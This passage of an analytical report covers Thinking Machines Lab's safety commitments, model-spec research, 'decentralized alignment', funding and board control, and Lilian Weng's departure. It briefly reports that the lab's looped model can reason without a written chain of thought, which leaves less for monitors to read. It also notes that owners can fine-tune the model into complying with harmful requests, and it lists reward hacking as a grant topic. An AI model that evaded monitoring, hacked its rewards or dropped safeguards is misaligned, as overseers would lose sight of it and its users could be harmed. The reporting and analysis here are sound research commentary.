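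A short wait may be defensible when stronger Chinese models are already downloadable. Releasing Inkling 2 Mini's weights on launch day may be too, since it is much weaker at programming than Inkling 2 Small. But the lab hasn't published a rule for how long to wait. In July it promised a more detailed framework covering evaluations, criteria for access and the conditions for stopping. It left open what evidence should justify each step and how to measure whether defenders are ready. In November it was still citing the July post, and the detailed framework does not appear to have come out. Until it does, the policy contains very few commitments that an outsider could check.

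### Sharing recipes, specs and research

That gap also counts against the second promise, to share recipes for safe AI. The July post, which the lab calls a high-level framework, describes the kinds of test the lab ran, but not how to repeat them or what result should stop a release.

The announcement of Inkling 2 Mini is more useful to other developers because it examines a problem for a common safety method, which is to read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble. Inkling 2 Mini's looped design lets it do more of its thinking without writing it down, and this might leave less for a monitor to read. Thinking Machines Lab looked at what the model can do without a written chain of thought and how well people can monitor it when it works as an agent.

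The lab has kept its third promise most clearly by funding outside research, though with credits instead of cash. It said in July that it would soon launch safety grants, and did so on 24 August. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in Tinker credits per grant for work on open-weight models. At the November price for training Inkling 2 Small, the maximum grant would pay for about 33 billion tokens, enough for many experiments. The suggested topics include safeguards that survive fine-tuning, filters for hazardous training data, and reward hacking, the subject of a long essay Weng wrote in 2024.

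Credits cost the lab less than their face value and get researchers using its product, but they pay for the kind of work it promised to support. Its earlier programme was more generous. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Interactivity Research Grants* (2026) offered $100,000 plus $25,000 in credits for research on live collaboration with AI, with safety as one of several suggested topics.

Scale AI tested Inkling against the lab's model spec, but the lab does not appear to have published the spec. This falls short of its launch statement, which named model specs as something it would share. A study that Schulman wrote with researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere shows how outsiders can use a model spec.

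Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where model specs contradict themselves or leave too much open. They began with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had AI models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a user wants a paragraph telling the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely save 50%, with no caveats. They also wrote versions in which the user clearly favored one of the two values. After removing failures, they had more than 410,000 scenarios.

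The researchers gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. An AI grader scored each answer from 0, strongly against a value, to 6, strongly for it. They then measured disagreement on a scenario *x* as the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taking whichever of the two values divided the models more:

D(x) = max(SD of scores on value 1, SD of scores on value 2)

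The researchers counted a disagreement score of 1.5 or more as high. For example, if six of twelve models were rated a neutral 3 and the other six were rated 6, the disagreement score would be exactly 1.5. Of about 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

The researchers next checked answers from five OpenAI models against OpenAI's model spec, the only detailed one then public. Three AI judges decided by majority vote whether each answer complied. All five models failed to comply in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where OpenAI's models strongly disagreed with each other. If every approach the models try breaks the rules, the rules may be at fault. For example, OpenAI's spec tells models to assume the user's best intentions and also to avoid enabling harm, so for some ambiguous requests a model breaks one rule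 by helping and the other by refusing.

The judges weren't very reliable, agreeing with each other only about 70% of the time. Some of the apparent failures must be their mistakes, although the researchers found that most of the disagreements they examined came from different readings of the spec. The study was possible only because OpenAI had published its rules. Outsiders would need Thinking Machines' own spec to run the same check on Inkling.

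Schulman is the study's only author from Thinking Machines Lab. No public source ties Weng to the study, to Inkling's safety tests or to the policy on open weights, which the lab published under the company's name within days of her departure. She may still have shaped any of the lab's own safety work.

### Decentralized alignment

In its July essay, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, Thinking Machines Lab also claims that many AIs shaped by their owners would be safer than a few whose values big laboratories choose. The lab calls this "decentralized alignment."

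Part of the lab's case is that if most people use a handful of AIs, whoever sets those AIs' values has a kind of control that others will want to seize. The danger grows if AI does most of the valuable work, because governments and companies that no longer depend on people's labor have less reason to look after them. The lab also worries that one model's quirks can pass to its successors and everyone who uses them, because developers use each model to generate training data for the next and to grade it.

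The lab also makes a technical argument that owners should put their values into the weights. If instructions can easily change a model's core behavior, attackers can easily manipulate it too. A central model therefore has to resist such changes to be safe, but this resistance prevents it from reflecting each user's values.

Zhang and colleagues found that when a spec left room for judgment, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, Gemini models emphasized emotional depth, and models from OpenAI and xAI favored efficiency. This is some evidence for the lab's view that a model carries its developer's values, but it also means that users already have more than one character to choose from. Customers who fine-tune Inkling all start from a single lab's choices and would probably keep most of them, so the resulting AIs may be less diverse than the lab hopes.

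Bad actors can use the same freedom, and the lab's own experiment showed that an owner can train Inkling to comply with harmful requests. The lab concedes this in its essay, quoting John von Neumann's 1955 remark that the useful and harmful sides of technology lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs". It replies that keeping people safe requires continuing judgment. It wants to give the people making those judgments stronger tools, and to find ways to make models safer without taking them away from their owners.

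This reply is mostly a research plan, and whether it is good enough depends on the harm. A diversity of models protects against a biased or captured model because people can turn to the others. It does little against someone who wants to make a biological weapon. One compliant model may be enough, however many others refuse, unless the defenders' models can stop the attack. The lab admits in its post on open weights that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders gain more.

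Well-meaning owners can also cause trouble. The lab's grants announcement cites experiments in which training a model on bad examples from one narrow subject made it misbehave far outside that subject. The lab asks researchers whether ordinary fine-tuning could do the same by accident. If it can, a company that trains a model on its own records may end up with a model whose values neither it nor the lab chose, and few companies would know how to check.

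## Funding, control and the departure of Weng and other founders

Thinking Machines Lab raised its first $2 billion before it had released a product. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz led the round in July 2025, and Accel and Nvidia were among the other investors, according to The Next Web's *Thinking Machines is in talks to raise $6bn, The Information reports*. Most startups raise a few million dollars in this kind of early fundraising, called a seed round.

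Bloomberg's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025), citing people familiar with the deal, reported that investors valued the lab at $10 billion before adding their money (the *pre-money valuation*). Including the $2 billion they invested, the lab was valued at $12 billion (the *post-money valuation*), so the new investors got about one sixth of the company.

Axios gives an $8 billion pre-money valuation instead, which would give the investors one fifth of the company. The difference probably comes from early talk of a "$10 billion valuation" that didn't specify whether this included the $2 billion. Most later coverage uses $12 billion post-money, which fits Bloomberg's figure.

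### Later talks and computing deals

Nine months after its launch, the lab was looking for up to $5 billion more at a valuation of at least $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines Lab reportedly seeks up to 5 billion dollars*. That was more than four times its July valuation, and Tinker, the lab's only product, was a few weeks old. The lab wanted the money for research, hiring and computing. The talks ended without a deal.

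The Next Web partly blames the founders' departures for the failed fundraising, but it also reports that investors turned the company down around November 2025, when at most one of the six co-founders, Andrew Tulloch, had left. The departures may have contributed to the failed fundraising, or the failed fundraising may have made it easier for rivals to recruit the other co-founders.

On 10 March 2026, the lab announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to install at least one gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems, with the first due in early 2027 (Thinking Machines Lab, 2026). A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The two companies also agreed to design training and serving systems for Nvidia's hardware. Nvidia made "a significant investment" in the lab at the same time, but neither company gave the amount. The lab also made a computing deal with Google Cloud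 that year, so it won't depend on the Nvidia systems alone.

A gigawatt of computing costs far more than the lab had raised, and by September the lab was in talks with investors again. An early version of The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* put the amount at $1 billion or more, and many outlets repeated that figure. The Information then revised the figure to between $5 billion and $6 billion, at a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion. Accel was in talks to lead the round, with Nvidia supplying about half the money.

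Amir Efrati, one of the reporters, said the details came from Andreessen Horowitz, which had briefed its own investors. As a shareholder, the firm benefits when people believe the company is worth more, but it also has good reason not to mislead the investors whose money it manages.

If the round closes on those terms, the lab will sell 11% to 13% of itself for at least two and a half times what it raised in 2025. The lab's value is hard to judge. One of The Information's reporters put its annualized revenue in the hundreds of millions of dollars, while TechCrunch's source said more than $100 million. The Next Web calculates that $40 billion would be 80 to 400 times revenue, which is very expensive even at the low end.

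The round does not appear to have closed. On 6 November, Стаценко's Russian news report *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* still described the lab as preparing to raise the money, and no announcement of a signed deal seems to have followed.

| Date | Event | Amount | Valuation | Status |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed round | $2 billion | $10 billion pre-money | Completed |
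| Late 2025 | Reported talks | Up to $5 billion | At least $50 billion | Ended without a deal |
| March 2026 | Nvidia investment | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Completed |
| From September 2026 | Reported talks | $5–6 billion | At least $40 billion pre-money | No sign of closing |

The funding Nvidia is discussing would be partly circular, because the lab would spend much of it on Nvidia's systems. Nvidia presents its involvement as support for American open-source AI, but it also has a commercial interest. The lab earns nothing directly from Inkling's weights. It charges for Tinker, and every customer who fine-tunes a model there needs chips.

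This alignment of interests helps the lab's open releases while it lasts. The reported sum would buy Nvidia only about 6% of the company, on top of whatever it already owns. Nvidia's influence would come more from the lab's need for its chips than from its shareholder votes.

### Murati's deciding vote

Thinking Machines Lab is a *public benefit corporation*, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public benefit. In Delaware, where most large US startups incorporate, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit. This gives them legal protection if they turn down a profitable plan they think would do harm.

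It gives outsiders very little power to make them do so. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, so customers and members of the public can't. The shareholders who sue must together hold at least 2% of the shares, which would be worth roughly $240 million at the lab's 2025 valuation.

Murati reportedly controls the board's decisions. Before the seed round closed, The Information saw documents that the lab had shared with potential investors. Under the proposed terms, Murati's vote on the board would equal all the other directors' votes combined, plus one.

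Murati has one more vote than all the other directors combined, however many there are. Suppose the board has five members: Murati, another co-founder, two investors and an independent director. The other four have one vote each, and Murati has five. If all four vote to delay the release of a model and Murati votes to go ahead, the release goes ahead by five votes to four. With nine other directors, Murati would have ten votes and would still win by one.

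The final agreement isn't public, so the terms may have changed before the investors signed. But The Next Web wrote in September 2026 that Murati held voting control over the board on major corporate decisions. Shareholders may also have rights that the board can't override, such as a vote on selling the company. Startup investors often negotiate for such rights, but there is no public record of what the lab's investors got.

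On these terms, a co-founder had little formal power and no right to block decisions. It isn't known whether Weng had a seat on the board, but even with one she could have persuaded every other director and still lost the vote. She could influence the company by arguing with Murati, by hiring and leading people, or by being someone the lab didn't want to lose. Most senior employees have influence in these ways, and it can be considerable.

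Murati was at OpenAI when its board dismissed Sam Altman. Under the reported terms, Thinking Machines Lab's board couldn't dismiss her without her consent.

In June 2026, after saying little in public for about eighteen months, Murati warned that AI has too few structural checks. This is hard to reconcile with her own control of the company. She may have meant governments and the wider industry, and a company can sensibly want outside rules that bind its competitors as well as itself. There is also a case for founder control in a company like this one, because it stops investors from forcing out a chief executive who delays a profitable release for safety reasons.

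But the same vote also protects a chief executive who releases a model too early. The lab's current safety policy contains few commitments that an outsider could check, and the board can't overrule Murati on how to apply it, so it is a weak structural check that works only when she agrees with it.

### The other founders leave

Tulloch was the first co-founder to leave, joining Meta in late 2025, according to The Next Web. Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reported that three members of the founding team made the same move that week. Thinking Machines Lab and OpenAI gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's departure.

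By May, 13 of the lab's 42 founding members had left, including those three co-founders, The Next Web reported. Weng's exit in July brought the total to at least 14, a third of the original group. Only two of the six co-founders, Murati and John Schulman, then remained.

Losing a third of the founding team was serious for a company whose main asset at the start was its staff, but the people who stayed and those who joined later could evidently still build what the lab had set out to build. Soumith Chintala, who co-created PyTorch, replaced Zoph as chief technology officer. The lab released its interaction models and all of its Inkling models after he took over.

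### Weng's farewell letter

Weng announced her departure on 27 July 2026, less than two weeks after the release of Inkling. She posted a message on X that she had already shared with her colleagues, in which she called leaving "a hard and sad decision". She attributed it to her health, without naming an illness, and to constant stress and workload, and said she had been considering it for months.

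Weng made clear that she wasn't leaving AI. According to 虎嗅网, she wrote that she still loved the field and enjoyed reading new research papers. She wanted her next job to have a clearer scope and a more predictable environment, and not to be a co-founder role.

The Next Web reports that Weng stepped down on Tuesday 28 July, but her post is dated Monday 27 July. 虎嗅网 gives 28 July as her last working day, so she probably announced her exit on Monday and finished on Tuesday. On Wednesday 29 July, OpenAI confirmed that she was returning to the company, where her work would include recursive self-improvement.

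Murati replied to the announcement, "We'll miss you," and added that she was glad Weng was putting her health first. Neither expressed any disagreement in public.

Weng also wrote a short follow-up on X about what she had enjoyed in the job. She described herself as driven by curiosity and said she took simple joy in learning and in "problems that are not well defined". She said being a co-founder was fun because it forced her to develop new perspectives on company strategy and team building. This is one of her few comments on what the role involved, and it suggests that a good part of it wasn't research.

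The follow-up has no clear date, so she may have written it before OpenAI confirmed her return. She doesn't appear to have made any other public comment on the move.

### Why she left

The departures of Weng and other co-founders are some evidence of trouble at Thinking Machines Lab, since people inside a company usually know more about its prospects than outsiders do. Four of the lab's six co-founders left within a year, and its attempt to raise money at a $50 billion valuation had failed.

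For Weng in particular, though, there is little evidence. Her letter praised Inkling and criticized nobody. Departing founders usually have reasons to be polite, including friends at the company and often shares in it, so the letter doesn't rule out private doubts. But nothing else she has said or done suggests she had any, and she stayed until the lab released its first model.

Axios takes a harsher view of AI founders in general. It says that earlier founders were known for enduring almost anything before giving up on a company, while AI founders often seem to leave once they have had enough. In October 2025, it had already suggested that investors should demand stronger terms to keep founders from leaving. Weng left only a year after the lab raised $2 billion, which fits this pattern, but the timing is weak evidence about her motives, and she gave a different reason.

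There is better evidence that larger rivals drew the co-founders away, at least as a group. All four went straight to OpenAI or Meta, and The Next Web reports that both companies were offering huge pay packages to the lab's staff. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading AI companies as a tightly connected ecosystem whose members hire from the same small pool of researchers, invest in each other and buy each other's services. In such a market, moving to a competitor is much less of a break than elsewhere, particularly for someone returning to a company where she had spent almost seven years.

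OpenAI confirmed Weng's return two days after her announcement, so they had very likely been talking beforehand. This doesn't show that OpenAI lured her away, since she had been considering her decision for months and people who have decided to leave often look for another job before saying so. Nobody has published the terms of her offer or said who approached whom.

The third possibility is that Weng wanted a different role but hadn't changed her mind about the work. 虎嗅网 argues for this explanation, which has the most direct evidence because she asked for almost exactly that in her letter. A research job at an established company would spare her a founder's share of the fundraising and recruiting.

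The Next Web objects that recursive self-improvement is not obviously calmer work, since the leading companies are racing towards it. That is a fair point about the field, but Weng asked for a job with a clearer scope, which a job in a competitive field can still have. Her hours and responsibilities at OpenAI aren't public, so it isn't possible to say whether she got what she wanted.

These explanations are compatible. Weng could have left because the role no longer suited her and chosen OpenAI because it offered a job that few other companies could. The first explanation is based on her own account, and the second is inferred from where she went.

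It is harder to tell whether her convictions changed. Her July essay was already about recursive self-improvement, so her new job was not a sudden change of subject. But the work differs from the lab's vision of people shaping AI where they do their work. She ended her letter with a line about a human future, then joined an effort to have AI do more of the research that people now do. That effort is consistent with her letter if people keep supervising such systems at the points that matter, as she argued they should in the essay. At OpenAI, she may help decide which points those are.
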